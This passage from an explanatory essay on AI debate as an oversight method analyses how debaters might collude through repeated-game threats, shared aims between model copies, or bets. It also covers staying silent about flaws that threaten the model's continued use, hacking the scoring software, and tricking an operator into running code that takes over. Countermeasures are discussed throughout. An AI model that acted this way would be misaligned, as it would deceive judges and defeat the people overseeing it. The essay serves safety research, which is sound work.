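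Repetition can change this through a trigger strategy, which *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) traces to Friedman's work on repeated games. Each debater stays silent about flaws until somebody exposes one, and from then on exposes every flaw it sees. Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor *δ*, the weight a debater gives to the next debate's reward relative to this one's. A debater with *δ* = 0 cares only about the present debate, and one with *δ* close to 1 cares about later debates almost as much.

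If Alice stays silent forever, her rewards are worth

0.8 + 0.8*δ* + 0.8*δ*² + … = 0.8 / (1 − *δ*)

If she exposes Bob's flaw now, she gets 1.0 once and 0.5 in every later debate, which is worth

1.0 + 0.5*δ* / (1 − *δ*)

Multiplying both values by 1 − *δ* shows that silence is at least as good as exposure if 0.8 ≥ 1 − 0.5*δ*, or *δ* ≥ 0.4. At *δ* = 0.3, silence is worth 1.14 and exposure 1.21, so a debater gains by breaking the arrangement. At *δ* = 0.5, silence is worth 1.60 and exposure 1.50, so neither debater gains by breaking it.

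The bonus in this example is too small to keep either debater from attacking in a single debate, but it can keep both from attacking over a series of debates if they weight the next debate at least two-fifths as much as the current one. They don't need a secret channel, because each can see in the transcript whether the other has attacked.

Debaters can sustain mutual silence about flaws only if the series has no end that both can foresee. If they know which debate is the last, they will both expose flaws in it. Neither can then use the last debate to threaten retaliation for flaws exposed in the one before, so they will expose flaws there too, and so on back to the first. Past debates must also be able to affect the debaters' later behavior, through memory or training. Even then, silence is only one possible result, since exposing every flaw in every debate remains an equilibrium for any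 *δ*.

A constant-sum payoff removes the reason for debaters to stay silent about each other's flaws. If the rewards in every debate add up to 1 and the rules treat both sides alike, each debater can secure an average of 0.5 by playing well, whatever the other does. An arrangement that gave Alice more than this over time would give Bob less than he could secure on his own, so he would leave it. Neither debater can reward the other's silence with more than 0.5 on average, or punish speaking with less, so future debates don't affect the best choice in the current one. Alice will therefore expose a flaw whenever doing so improves her prospects in the current debate.

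Recent work on debate protocols has kept this feature. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines debate as a zero-sum game and counts a protocol as successful only if *every* equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. The repeated game with a bonus would fail this test once *δ* reaches 0.4, because it would then have a silent equilibrium as well as the critical one, and the debaters would prefer the silent one.

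### What happens when learning agents keep meeting

The nearest evidence on whether AI systems would arrive at such an arrangement comes from pricing experiments, where two AI agents set prices for competing sellers. Both sellers earn more if prices stay high, at the buyers' expense, so the buyers are in roughly the same position as the judge.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the role of patience directly in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and saw their own prices, sales and profits but did not know how demand worked. The researchers varied patience by telling each agent to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

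| Pair of agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Both short-sighted | About 0% |
| One with less data on the other's past prices | 7% |
| Both patient, one model larger than the other (32 and 14 billion parameters) | 21% |

The repeated-game argument predicts the results in the first three rows, and in their written reasoning the patient agents stressed the need to avoid price wars. The last two rows also matter for debate. Hiding information about a rival's behaviour weakened collusion, but a debater has to read its opponent's arguments to answer them, so a designer can't easily hide an attack. Pairing a large model with a smaller one hardly weakened collusion. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, although they took longer to settle.

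Agents may not even need a threat to gain together. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, compared agents that always faced the same rival with agents re-paired at random. The agents set prices using a simple learning rule that kept a table of how profitable each price had been. Keeping the same partner raised average profits during training by 27% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit (95% confidence interval 20% to 35%), and the effect was positive in all twenty paired runs.

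In half of the conditions, Arslan and colleagues hid the rival's prices, so an agent could not see a price cut or punish it. The price at which the agents settled still rose by as much as it did overall. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. One possible explanation is that two agents who keep meeting also do well at the same times. When one tries a high price, the other suddenly earns much more from whatever it was doing, and both come to expect more from high prices. The researchers' tests are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

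*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* reports an earlier experiment that also suggests a familiar partner matters. When the experimenters gave trained agents new partners, the agents' profit gains fell from 85% to about 20%, and further learning restored only part of the loss.

Similarly, *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model agents that repeatedly reviewed one another's work under a shared score gradually began approving work without the evidence the rules required.

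None of these agents argued before a judge, so we can infer little about debate from the size of the effects. But the results make it risky to assume that collusion requires planning. In self-play, a debater faces a copy of itself, the most persistent partner possible. Under a constant-sum reward, no outcome rewards both copies well, so nothing would reinforce this kind of drift. A shared bonus might reinforce it, and then a low discount factor would be less reassuring than the calculation above suggests. Rotating a debater through several opponents seems a sensible precaution, but it would need testing on debaters.

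### Two experts with the same bias

Economists reached a related conclusion by modeling expert advice. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who consults two informed but biased experts, one after the other. As in Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, nobody can verify what the experts say. The paper compares experts biased in the same direction with experts biased in opposite directions.

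If both experts want a higher decision than the decision-maker would like, consulting both is never better than consulting just one. If one expert wants a higher decision and the other a lower one, consulting both is always beneficial. When each expert speaks only once, the experts don't reveal everything they know in either case. If their biases are opposite, a longer exchange that allows rebuttal may get them to reveal everything.

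The earlier argument that opposition cannot make cheap talk informative applies to debaters who care only about winning, and so want the same verdict whatever the truth is. What these experts want depends on the truth, so the decision-maker can learn from their disagreement. Suppose the right decision is 0.5, Alice wants 0.6 and Bob wants 0.4. They rank the decisions between 0.4 and 0.6 in opposite order, but both prefer 0.6 to 0.9.

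Experts with opposite biases, like Alice and Bob, can still share an interest in keeping the decision roughly right, and that shared interest doesn't harm the decision-maker. Krishna and Morgan's result therefore doesn't show that debaters' interests should be *completely* opposed, as they are under a zero-sum payoff. It is a reason to avoid giving debaters a shared interest in moving the judge the same way. A bonus that both debaters receive when their answers look good creates such an interest, since both then want a more favourable judge. The larger the bonus is compared with the prize for winning, the more the debaters resemble two experts with the same bias, and the less the judge gains by listening to both.

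### Where joint penalties might fit

A designer can guard against muddled debates without penalising the debaters. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the rule that chooses an answer can be separate from the rule that rewards the debaters, and they mention letting the judge ignore a suspicious or uninformative debate. If Alice's timetables leave the traveller too confused to judge, the traveller can disregard both recommendations and each debater still gets half a point. Alice then has the same reason to mention the ferry as under the draw rule, and nobody acts on a verdict the judge guessed.

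A designer can also reward better answers without giving the debaters a common interest. Kovařík and Carey suggest dividing a fixed total in inverse proportion to each answer's distance from the judge's final belief. If Alice's answer is 0.1 away and Bob's is 0.3 away, she gets three-quarters of the total and he gets one quarter. But these rewards don't distinguish two good answers from two bad ones, because two equally wrong answers split the total the same way as two that are equally close to the truth.

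Kovařík's argument against joint rewards is limited to debate used to check whether an AI system's answer is safe, where the user depends on somebody having a reason to report the flaws. As a quick test of any proposed rule change, he suggested imagining the debaters as greedy, extremely clever people and asking whether the change would give them a conflict of interests. For other uses of argument, he thought that penalising both AI systems for confusing a human might be desirable. If the purpose is to improve the judge's own reasoning, for instance, an argument that leaves the judge confused has failed whichever side made it. He saw no good case for using adversarial debate for that purpose, though he was quite uncertain about this, and he asked designers to state the intended use before they change the payoff.

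## Can debaters share interests although their score is zero-sum?

A zero-sum payoff rule makes the debaters' scores opposed, but not necessarily their aims. A trained debater may want something besides its score, or may expect a plan to turn out differently from how its opponent expects. If two debaters, Alice and Bob, both want some outcome *S*, each in effect pursues *W* + *λS*, where *W* is its own chance of winning and *λ* is the weight it gives to *S*. Rewarding only *W* does not remove *S*, because training may have led the debaters to want it, and the designer then doesn't know what *S* is or how large *λ* is.

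### Two versions of "winning"

Whenever a debater wins in training, the judge presses a button, a current flows, a computer records the verdict, and a number in the training program goes up. A debater that learned to aim at any one of these would behave the same way during training. Similarly, the agent that Shah and colleagues described succeeded by following a bot until the bot took a wrong route. Two debaters trained separately might learn to aim at different events.

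Suppose that Alice wants the judge to press the button with her name on it, while Bob wants the computer to record his name:

| What happens | Alice gets what she wants | Bob gets what he wants |
|---|---|---|
| Judge presses "Alice", computer records Alice | Yes | No |
| Judge presses "Bob", computer records Bob | No | Yes |
| Judge presses "Alice", computer records Bob | Yes | Yes |
| Judge presses "Bob", computer records Alice | No | No |

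The two aims are exactly opposed in the first two rows, which are the only ones that occur in training. The third row requires a fault between the button and the computer, which both debaters would welcome. A reader of Kovařík's argument for zero-sum payoffs gave a cruder example, in which one AI wants a human finger near the button and the other wants no current in the wire. They work together to unplug the button and then bring a finger to it.

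That reader thought debate could work with either aim as long as both debaters had the same one. This is true of the aims in the table. If both debaters care about the button, one of them always loses. But if both debaters can get what they want, their aims are no longer opposed. In another example from the same discussion, each AI wants the highest possible voltage in its own wire, and the judge's switch sends one volt to one wire or the other. Both AIs would gain by persuading the judge to connect their wires to a high-voltage supply.

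Irving and colleagues suggested using the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for both debaters, to keep them equally strong. Sharing weights also makes the debaters less likely to learn different proxies for winning. They might still do so if their roles differ, for example if one solves problems and the other criticises the solutions.

### Betting on the verdict

Even debaters with exactly opposed aims can favour the same plan if they disagree about where it will lead. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate this with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5, so he prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above five-sixths. Both can believe this at once, although they can't both be right, and they wouldn't fight if their beliefs were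 similar.

Debaters could make a similar arrangement. Suppose that Alice and Bob are evenly matched, so each expects 0.5 from arguing about the traveller's holiday. They also disagree about an open question in physics that a laboratory will soon settle. Alice gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, and Bob gives "no" a probability of 0.8. If they can talk the traveller into letting the laboratory's result decide the debate, with "yes" counting as a win for Alice, their prospects look like this:

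| How they settle the debate | Alice expects | Bob expects | Total they will actually receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By arguing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| By a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| By the open question | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

The score is still constant-sum. Alice's and Bob's expected scores add up to 1.6 only because they calculate them with different probabilities. Neither will point out that the physics result has nothing to do with Bali or Alaska, since each would expect to lose 0.3 by going back to the argument. The traveller therefore gets a verdict that doesn't depend on which destination is better.

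More generally, let *v* be Alice's chance of winning by argument, *p* the probability she gives to "yes", and *q* the probability Bob gives to "no". The deal looks better than arguing to both of them if

*p* > *v* and *q* > 1 − *v*

Adding these inequalities shows that the deal can appeal to both debaters only if *p* + *q* is greater than 1. If Alice and Bob agree about the physics, *p* + *q* is exactly 1, so it can't. With *p* = *q* = 0.8, the deal appeals to both whenever *v* is between 0.2 and 0.8, so even a debater who is well ahead may accept.

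The coin in the table does not help the debaters, and a more elaborate random device would not either, provided they agreed on its probabilities. In *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, Forges and Ray (2024) review Robert Aumann's 1974 work on players who base their moves on outside events. In one of his games, a device that gives each player partial information about a random draw raises both payoffs to 5, from 4⅔ in the best equilibrium without it. Aumann made clear that this cannot happen in a two-person zero-sum game. But he also considered events whose probabilities people may disagree about, such as horse races and elections, and the open question is an event of this kind.

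People may even prefer a bet when it reduces the total they share. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which a robot will divide a cake between two people who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. One is 90% sure that the cake is red, and the other is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this to the 20 they would get from sharing, although sharing is worth 40 in total and the bet only 30. When debaters have a constant-sum score, a bet between them doesn't reduce their total score.

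These deals require people to keep disagreeing after each learns what the other believes. When Alice learns that Bob would take the other side of her bet, she has a reason to wonder what he knows. Critch and Russell describe as critical their assumption that each person knows what the other believes and still sees no reason to change their mind. A prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before receiving any private information. *Deludedly Agreeing to Agree* (2013) states the No Betting Theorem for models with finitely many possibilities. Under this theorem, people have a common prior if and only if there is no bet that they could all commonly know to be favourable to each of them. Two copies of a model that start with the same prior could therefore learn different facts and still find no bet that both openly expect to win.

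Kovařík made a similar point in reply to his readers. He had assumed that the debaters were copies, and he thought this would rule out most of these cases, leaving only those where the copies somehow diverge during the debate.

The theorem assumes that agents have consistent probabilities, which language models may not have. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, at least one model gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions. Those questions concerned morals and opinions, so the result is only weak evidence about how a model estimates probabilities. But two copies with different instructions might disagree just because they read different prompts, and the theorem would not rule out a bet between them.

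### What copies have in common

Making the debaters identical helps with mismatched proxies and beliefs, but it also gives them the same other aims. Two copies that each aim for "I win" are in conflict, because Alice wants Alice to win and Bob wants Bob to win. But if an aim doesn't refer to the debater that holds it, such as "this model stays in use" or "people follow this model's advice", both copies want the same outcome. If training leaves a model with an aim like that, both debaters have it, and each has good reason to expect that the other does too.

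Irving and colleagues proposed letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. They expected this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. The same access might let two copies of the same model confirm that they share an aim, while the judge sees only their words.

Debaters who share an aim can still have reason to criticize each other. Suppose Alice could raise her chance of winning from 50% to 90% by exposing a flaw in Bob's answer, but doing so would lower the chance that the user keeps the model in service from 95% to 85%. Her chance of winning would rise by 40 percentage points and the chance of continued use would fall by 10, so she would keep quiet only if she valued continued use more than four times as much as a win.

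Now suppose that the flaw reveals something alarming about the model itself, and exposing it would cut the chance of continued use to 15%. The gain is still 0.4, but the loss is 0.8, so Alice keeps quiet if continued use is worth more than half a win. A moderate shared aim could therefore leave ordinary criticism intact and suppress criticism that would make the user distrust both debaters. A designer who tested debates on factual errors might see nothing wrong. (A debater may also serve a further aim without hiding anything false, by choosing among true statements.)

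Two different models are less likely to share an aim beyond the score, though similar training could still give them one. They may also again differ in their proxies and beliefs, and it is harder to keep them equally strong as debaters.

### What a reward for verdicts makes useful

Even a debater whose only terminal goal is to win has reasons to seek influence. Its words affect the judge's opinion, the judge announces a verdict, a program records the verdict, and training turns the record into a reward. Influence at any of these points could help the debater, but each kind requires it to foresee certain things and to treat certain parts of the world as something it can affect.

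| Instrumental goal | What the debater must foresee | What it must be able to influence | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence over the judge's opinion | How the judge will react to an argument | The judge, through words about the question | One debater, at the other's expense |
| Influence through promises or threats | What the judge hopes for or fears after the debate | The judge, through words about other matters | One debater, at the other's expense |
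| Influence over the recorded verdict | How a verdict becomes a reward | Software, or a person who operates it | One debater, or both if the record can show two winners |
| Influence over what happens later | Future debates, retraining or use | The world beyond the present debate | Often both, especially if they are copies |

Pursuing the first goal takes no more foresight than arguing honestly. It includes exploiting what Kovařík and Carey call a "bug" in the human judge, which they compare to a software bug in the debate. A reward for a single verdict gives a debater no reason to pursue the fourth goal, because nothing that happens afterwards can change that verdict. The debater would need to care about later rewards, or about something other than reward. The zero-sum score gives less protection against the goals near the bottom of the table, because both debaters can benefit from them.

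METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes AI agents that cooperated, apparently to learn how they were scored. This is some evidence that AI agents take an interest in the scoring process, although these agents were not debating.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues considered an attack in which Alice, a misaligned debater, could hack the debate software so that the game was no longer zero-sum and both debaters would "win forever". They noted that Bob, her opponent, could win by pointing out what she was doing. But if the attack would make Bob a winner too, he has to compare that win with the one he would get by exposing her.

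Let *s* be the probability that the attack succeeds with Bob's help, and *δ* his discount factor. Suppose that success pays him 1 in every debate from now on and that failure pays nothing, now or later. If he reports Alice, he wins this debate for certain and averages 0.5 in later ones. He does better by helping her if

*s* / (1 − *δ*) > 1 + 0.5*δ* / (1 − *δ*)

which simplifies to *s* > 1 − *δ*/2. If Bob cares only about the present debate (*δ* = 0), he never gains by helping. At *δ* = 0.9, he gains if the attack has a better than 55% chance of success. The constant-sum argument against long-term collusion no longer protects the judge, because it assumed that the debaters could not change the scoring.

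### Michael Cohen's worry about the operator

Debaters can also be dangerous even when their aims are completely opposed. Michael Cohen argued in *The “AI Debate” Debate* that either debater could gain by fooling the operator into running a program that seizes control of the world, takes the operator's place and declares that debater the winner.

Cohen began with a single superintelligent chatbot that can only print words on a screen and read what an operator types. Its horizon is the number of future inputs it tries to influence. He was fairly sure that a chatbot with a horizon of one would never construct an argument that threatened humanity's existence. With a long enough horizon, he thought it very likely that the chatbot would take over the world to control its inputs. Developers could start with a short horizon and lengthen it until the chatbot became useful, which he called the "tiptoe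 approach". But how long a horizon is useful, and how long is dangerous, might vary by topic, and he thought a debate about how to stop people deploying dangerous AI could be particularly risky.

Having an opponent in the debate did little to reassure him. He compared the debaters to two equally good basketball players shooting at one hoop from opposite sides, each trying to score first. Their shots may often collide above the hoop, but if the shot isn't too difficult, one will probably go in eventually. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the opponent, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded.

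A zero-sum score rewards Alice for warning the operator about Bob's code, but not for advising the operator never to run code from either debater. If the debaters are equally matched, that advice would block both their attempts and leave her chance of winning at one half.

Cohen proposed putting a box around the human moderator and ending the debate as soon as the moderator leaves. Any code the moderator ran afterwards would come too late to affect the verdict, so a debater that wanted only to win this debate would gain nothing by asking the moderator to run it. Cohen described the usual AI box as "a box with a giant hole in it", because it confines the machine but lets people outside read its messages and act on them. He thought his version would remove the need to limit the horizon. Developers could then test whether judges can follow the arguments, since he did not consider it an existential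 danger if they can't.

The box removes a reason for the debaters to influence the outside world during the debate, but it does not help if they care about what happens afterwards. Two copies that want people to follow their advice would be content for the moderator to leave with a false belief.

One reader questioned whether even a horizon of one is safe, because a single input may be a long time coming. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the researchers go on a month's holiday before they type again. An agent trying to influence only the next input then maximises

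0.999*U* + 0.001*V*

where *U* is its reward if they stay and *V* its reward if they go. If it can prepare for the holiday at almost no cost to *U*, it may try to create a more powerful system that will control the next input. Cohen answered that his chatbot could only print words and had no way of choosing which programs to run. The reader accepted that an agent limited to one word out and one word in would probably be safe, but called it totally useless. Cohen agreed that it would be useless, and said the questions that mattered were at what horizon a chatbot becomes useful and at what horizon it becomes dangerous. His box would prevent the holiday case in a debate, because the moderator's departure would end it.

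In a different reply to *The “AI Debate” Debate*, a critic argued that debate has to produce answers good enough to help people control malicious AI systems, which a safe but weak version could not do. The critic added that developers who can't protect themselves from an AI in their own laboratory probably couldn't protect themselves from AI systems elsewhere. Cohen objected that an AI with an unlimited horizon is not under careful control. He also expected the leading projects to have a few months, and perhaps more than a year, before others could build something equally dangerous. If so, a box might determine whether people survive the first such system. The critic expected very valuable AI systems to be widespread well before then, and Cohen became less confident and suggested planning for both possibilities.

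### Kovařík's three problems

In response to such worries, Kovařík divided the task of making debate work into three problems, each of which takes the solution of the previous one for granted:

1. Debaters use only words to get the human to choose them as the winner, and have no other terminal goal.
2. They use those words to convince the human that their own answer is better. They do not jointly persuade the human to reward them both, and if one could brainwash the human, the other is able and motivated to prevent it.
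3. They convince the human only of things that are safe and useful.

He thought his case for zero-sum payoffs concerned the second problem, and that most discussion of debate concerned the third. The first arises with any advanced AI. He argued that a designer can rely on the opponent to solve the second and third problems, but that one who relies on the opponent to solve the first has already made a mistake.

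One reader hoped that the opposing debater would help prevent strange outcomes, because in a perfectly zero-sum game at least one debater dislikes any given outcome of that kind. For example, if Alice found a way to send radio signals from her computer's memory, Bob might be able to jam them with noise.

This defence works only if Bob wants to win more than he wants whatever Alice's signals would achieve, and ensuring that he does is part of the first problem. Relying on this is riskier when the debaters are copies of the same model. Suppose one trained model in ten has an aim that would make it keep quiet about such an attack. Two independently trained models would both have the aim one time in a hundred, but two copies would both have it one time in ten. Kovařík's claim therefore seems right about shared aims. If the designer can't establish that one debater only wants to win, adding a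 copy of it provides no independent assurance.

The opponent can still help when an attack benefits only Alice, because Bob then has every reason to report it. Irving and colleagues relied on this to counter attempts to manipulate the judge. They thought a single short sentence was unlikely to be enough to manipulate the judge, so keeping statements short would give the other debater time to warn them. Short statements would also help meet Kovařík's requirement that no debater can brainwash the human in a single statement.

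They were uneasy about how far to trust it, however. People are safer if debaters stay honest throughout training, and also safer if debate can correct a sudden, large departure from honesty. A system that relies only on debaters staying honest probably can't withstand such a departure. An agent learning to manipulate the judge might give itself away by suddenly winning every time it spoke first, but that warning would come too late if its first successful attempt let it escape human control.

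## Can a debater argue honestly and still pursue another aim?

The true answer to a question often has more evidence behind it than a debater needs to win, so the debater can choose which evidence to present with a latent objective in mind. Holland and colleagues distinguish whether the judge reaches the right verdict from what else the judge comes to believe during the debate. Discussions of debate tend to treat the two as one.

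### Choosing evidence about a bridge

In one example, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and one debater also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can prove that the bridge is unsafe using evidence that also points to neglect. Every statement is true and the verdict is correct, but the judge forms a view about the cause that nobody in the debate has examined.

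Holland and colleagues write the debater's combined objective as

*U* = *Φ* + *λΨ*

where *Φ* is its performance on the task (here 1 for a win and 0 for a loss), *Ψ* is its latent objective, and *λ* is the weight it gives to *Ψ*. This resembles the earlier formula *W* + *λS*, but *S* was something both debaters wanted. *Ψ* can belong to one debater alone, and the opponent may know nothing about it.

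Suppose Alice argues that the bridge is unsafe and Bob argues that it is safe. Alice has time to present two facts. Let *Ψ* be the judge's belief that the owner neglected maintenance, and let *λ* be 0.2. Bob cares only about winning.

| Alice's evidence | Alice's chance of winning | Judge's belief in neglect | Alice's objective | Bob's objective | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked beam, flood damage | 0.90 | 30% | 0.96 | 0.10 | 1.06 |
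| Rust, worn bolts | 0.90 | 80% | 1.06 | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| Rust, worn bolts, if the judge finds them less convincing | 0.85 | 80% | 1.01 | 0.15 | 1.16 |

The payoff rule is constant-sum, since the two chances of winning add up to 1 in every row. But the debaters' objectives don't add up to a constant, so the game they are playing is non-zero-sum. Both prefer the third row to the first, because Alice gains influence over the judge's beliefs in return for a slightly lower chance of winning, and Bob's chance rises by the same amount.

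Bob therefore gains nothing by correcting the judge's impression of the owner. Doing so would also weaken his own case, because the obvious correction is to mention the flood, which is another reason to think the bridge is unsafe.

Alice prefers the third row to the first only if *λ* is above 0.1. She loses nothing by choosing the second row, so any positive weight is enough for her to prefer it to the first. A designer therefore can't assume a latent aim is too weak to matter when the debater can pursue it without loss. Holland and colleagues call the general threat *task-admissible latent optimisation*, in which the debater keeps its task performance at an acceptable level and uses whatever freedom remains to pursue something else.

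### Ten correct answers

A debater can also argue honestly and pursue another aim when a question has several correct answers. Suppose a traveller wants a hotel in Bali with a pool, a late check-in and a price below some limit. Ten hotels qualify, and Alice has the same chance of winning whichever of them she names. A debater with no preference would name each one 10% of the time, but Alice names her favourite 30% of the time.

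None of Alice's answers is wrong, and training on verdicts gives her no reason to change, because all ten hotels win equally often. Her preference shows only across many debates, so a traveller who asks once can't detect it. Over ten debates, a debater with no preference would have about a 7% chance of naming Alice's favourite hotel at least three times, so three mentions are weak evidence. Over 100 debates, Alice would name it about 30 times instead of 10, which would almost never happen by chance.

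A pattern can also appear without any aim behind it. Holland and colleagues describe a program that searches a list at random until it finds a correct entry. If three-quarters of the correct entries are in one half of the list, the program's answer will come from that half three times out of four. Anyone who sees the answer learns something about where the correct entries are, even though the program was only searching for one of them.

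### Small biases over many rounds

To measure the effect, Holland and colleagues used a formal model from work on doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge checks only a small part of a long computation. In each round, one debater reports a probability and the opponent either accepts or challenges it. After a challenge, the judge makes its own estimate, for instance by consulting human judgement, and rules against the debater who made the report if the estimate and the report differ by 1/(4*d*) or more. The number *d* is at least 150 and is larger for computations in which small errors matter more. All the estimates are slightly noisy, so the judge has to allow some tolerance, and a range of reports will pass.

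The latent objective in this model is to tell the judge something about a hidden yes-or-no matter that is not part of the question. Two of the theorems together describe the danger:

- If the debater's bias is below 1/(16*d*), it hardly affects who wins. Against an honest opponent, the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the computation itself comes out in its favour.
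- What the judge could learn about the hidden matter grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds, until there is little left to learn. It also grows with the square of the bias, so doubling the bias has four times the effect.

A larger bias therefore works faster, but an honest opponent is more likely to catch it. The second theorem also assumes that the hidden matter is uncertain at first and that no step of the computation has a nearly certain outcome.

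With *d* at 150, the first theorem covers only tiny biases, up to 1/2400, or about 0.04 percentage points. The square of that bias multiplied by the number of rounds reaches 1 only after 5.76 million rounds. The theorem gives a minimum, so the judge might learn faster, and a round here is a single step of a computation, not a spoken turn. The result shows that such a channel can exist in principle, but it gives little indication of how much a debater could convey in a short debate in ordinary language. In such a debate, choosing between two true facts about a bridge probably gives the debater much more freedom than a rounding error in a probability does.

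The measure also counts information whether or not it does harm. A judge might be glad to learn, for example, that the owner neglected the bridge. Holland and colleagues mention an alternative, which is to measure how close the judge's belief comes to the one the debater wants the judge to hold. That would fit the worry about manipulation better, but their theorems don't use it.

### Letting the opponent challenge a drift

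Holland and colleagues argue that rewarding debaters extra for accurate reports is not enough in general to remove the bias, because a debater may gain more on its latent objective than it loses in reward. Their countermeasure lets the opponent make a second kind of challenge, which claims that the debater's reports have drifted in one direction over the last *W* rounds. The judge then makes fresh estimates for all those rounds and adds up the differences between the reports and the estimates. Random errors partly cancel out while a steady bias accumulates, so the judge can detect a bias too small to show in any single round.

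When the debater is defending a true claim, the new protocol has these bounds:

| The debater's reports | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| No added bias | At least 3/5, whatever the opponent does |
| A steady bias of at least 1/(*d*√*W*) | At most 1/150, against an honest opponent |

The opponent now wins by exposing the bias, so it finally has a stake in the second term of the debater's objective.

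This increases the judge's work but not the debaters' sampling per round. To halve the smallest bias that the guarantee covers, the judge has to check a window four times as long. The window must be longer than 256 rounds to cover any of the biases that the first theorem showed to carry almost no penalty. A window of 1,024 rounds covers the upper half of them, but requires the judge to draw about 2,600 times as many samples as a challenge to one report does.

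The guarantee is also narrow. It applies only to a steady bias in one direction and, as Holland and colleagues acknowledge, it limits the strategy they studied but does not make the transcript safe in general. It requires an opponent that tries to win, and a copy of the debater with the same latent aim might stay silent. Most importantly, it requires a correct value to compare each report with. Nobody knows what share of Alice's facts about the bridge *ought* to concern maintenance, so a judge in that debate could not measure her drift.

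### A second game for the free choices

*Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't need such a value. It addresses tasks with many acceptable solutions, such as writing code or giving research advice. An AI system advising on experiments might give sound advice every time but systematically leave out things the researchers had overlooked.

One commenter objected that ordinary criticism could deal with this example. If people would recognise the omission once somebody pointed it out, an answer that included the missing information would score better, and a rival would gain by mentioning it. The commenter thought the central problem was an answer that does well on everything people can check while very subtly serving a side aim. One author replied that an explanation people can follow may be hard to find, and that harm can build up over many steps that each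 look fine.

The proposal is a further zero-sum game, played over the choice of output:

1. Bob picks a rule that labels some outputs as bad, and hides it from Alice.
2. Alice produces an output.
3. If Bob's rule does not label it bad, Alice wins.
4. If the rule does label it bad, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that scores about as well and that his rule accepts.

In the hotel example, Bob's rule could be to reject one particular hotel. If Alice names that hotel, Bob names another that suits the traveller equally well, and wins. His best plan is to reject whichever hotel she names most often:

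| How Alice chooses | She names her favourite | Correct answers | Bob's best chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Leaning towards her favourite | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| Always her favourite | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Alice does best by choosing evenly, and Bob doesn't have to know why she liked that hotel. If only one hotel qualified, Bob couldn't offer an alternative, so Alice would lose nothing by always naming it.

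When Alice chooses evenly between options, the quality of her outputs depends on what those options are. Pfau and Irving assume that near every bad output there is a good one that scores about as well. This would be true if bad outputs were good ones with a removable flaw. At least half of Alice's outputs are then good. Pfau and Irving call this a weak goal, and the commenter thought it was a fatal problem for the proposal. Bob could just as well write rules that reject *good* outputs, and an otherwise harmless Alice would then have to produce bad ones about half the time.

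The author answered that rules about harm are a small part of the rules Bob could use, and that an output with several harmful features would tend to score visibly worse. He thought the game might stop Alice from serving the same side aim again and again. He agreed that keeping the total probability of harmful outputs low required a very strong assumption, and he doubted that it held for backdoors in code. The objection seems right for any task where a single bad output is a disaster. But spreading the choices helps where harm comes from repetition, as with the hotel.

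With unlimited computing power, the game has the same solution as existing training methods that reward a model for being unpredictable. Pfau and Irving expected those methods to be intractable in most cases. An imperfect model can also satisfy them by varying trivial details, such as the names of variables in a program. They suggested limiting Bob to rules that a short prompt can describe, since no short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming. They also warned that Alice and Bob might collude if they shared a misaligned goal. The commenter preferred to penalise a model for continuing a piece of work differently from how a human would. The author replied that this would limit the AI to human level and require a supply of capable people.

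The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) still treats the matter as open. Its list of research problems, *Computational Complexity Theory*, includes the question of whether anyone can prove that a system chooses arbitrarily among equally good options.

### What a test would have to measure

Both proposals are theoretical, and neither paper reports an experiment with language models. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists questions on which UK AISI knew of no earlier work. These include a simple benchmark for the problem and a protocol in which one team attacks a solution and another defends it.

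*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) shows how to measure a preference among acceptable answers. The researchers gave models 20 kinds of programming task that needed an outside service, such as storage or translation, for which several companies offered comparable options. They compared ten models with ties to one of these companies with three that had none. The comparison matters because all models tend to choose certain services. In one messaging task, every model except Amazon's wrote code for Google's service, so a Google model that did the same showed no special preference.

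Six of the ten models favoured their own company's services by a statistically significant margin. The largest effect was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which chose Google's services 18.8 percentage points more often than the unconnected models did. The gap was 39.2 points when it wrote a ten-file project. Showing the models a list of alternatives did not reliably reduce the effect. In the ten-file projects, the list cut the effect for Amazon's Nova Pro from 51.0 points to 10.6 but raised it for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13.1 to 19.6. Catal and colleagues stress that these figures are not evidence of intent, and that the services were not always equally popular or mature.

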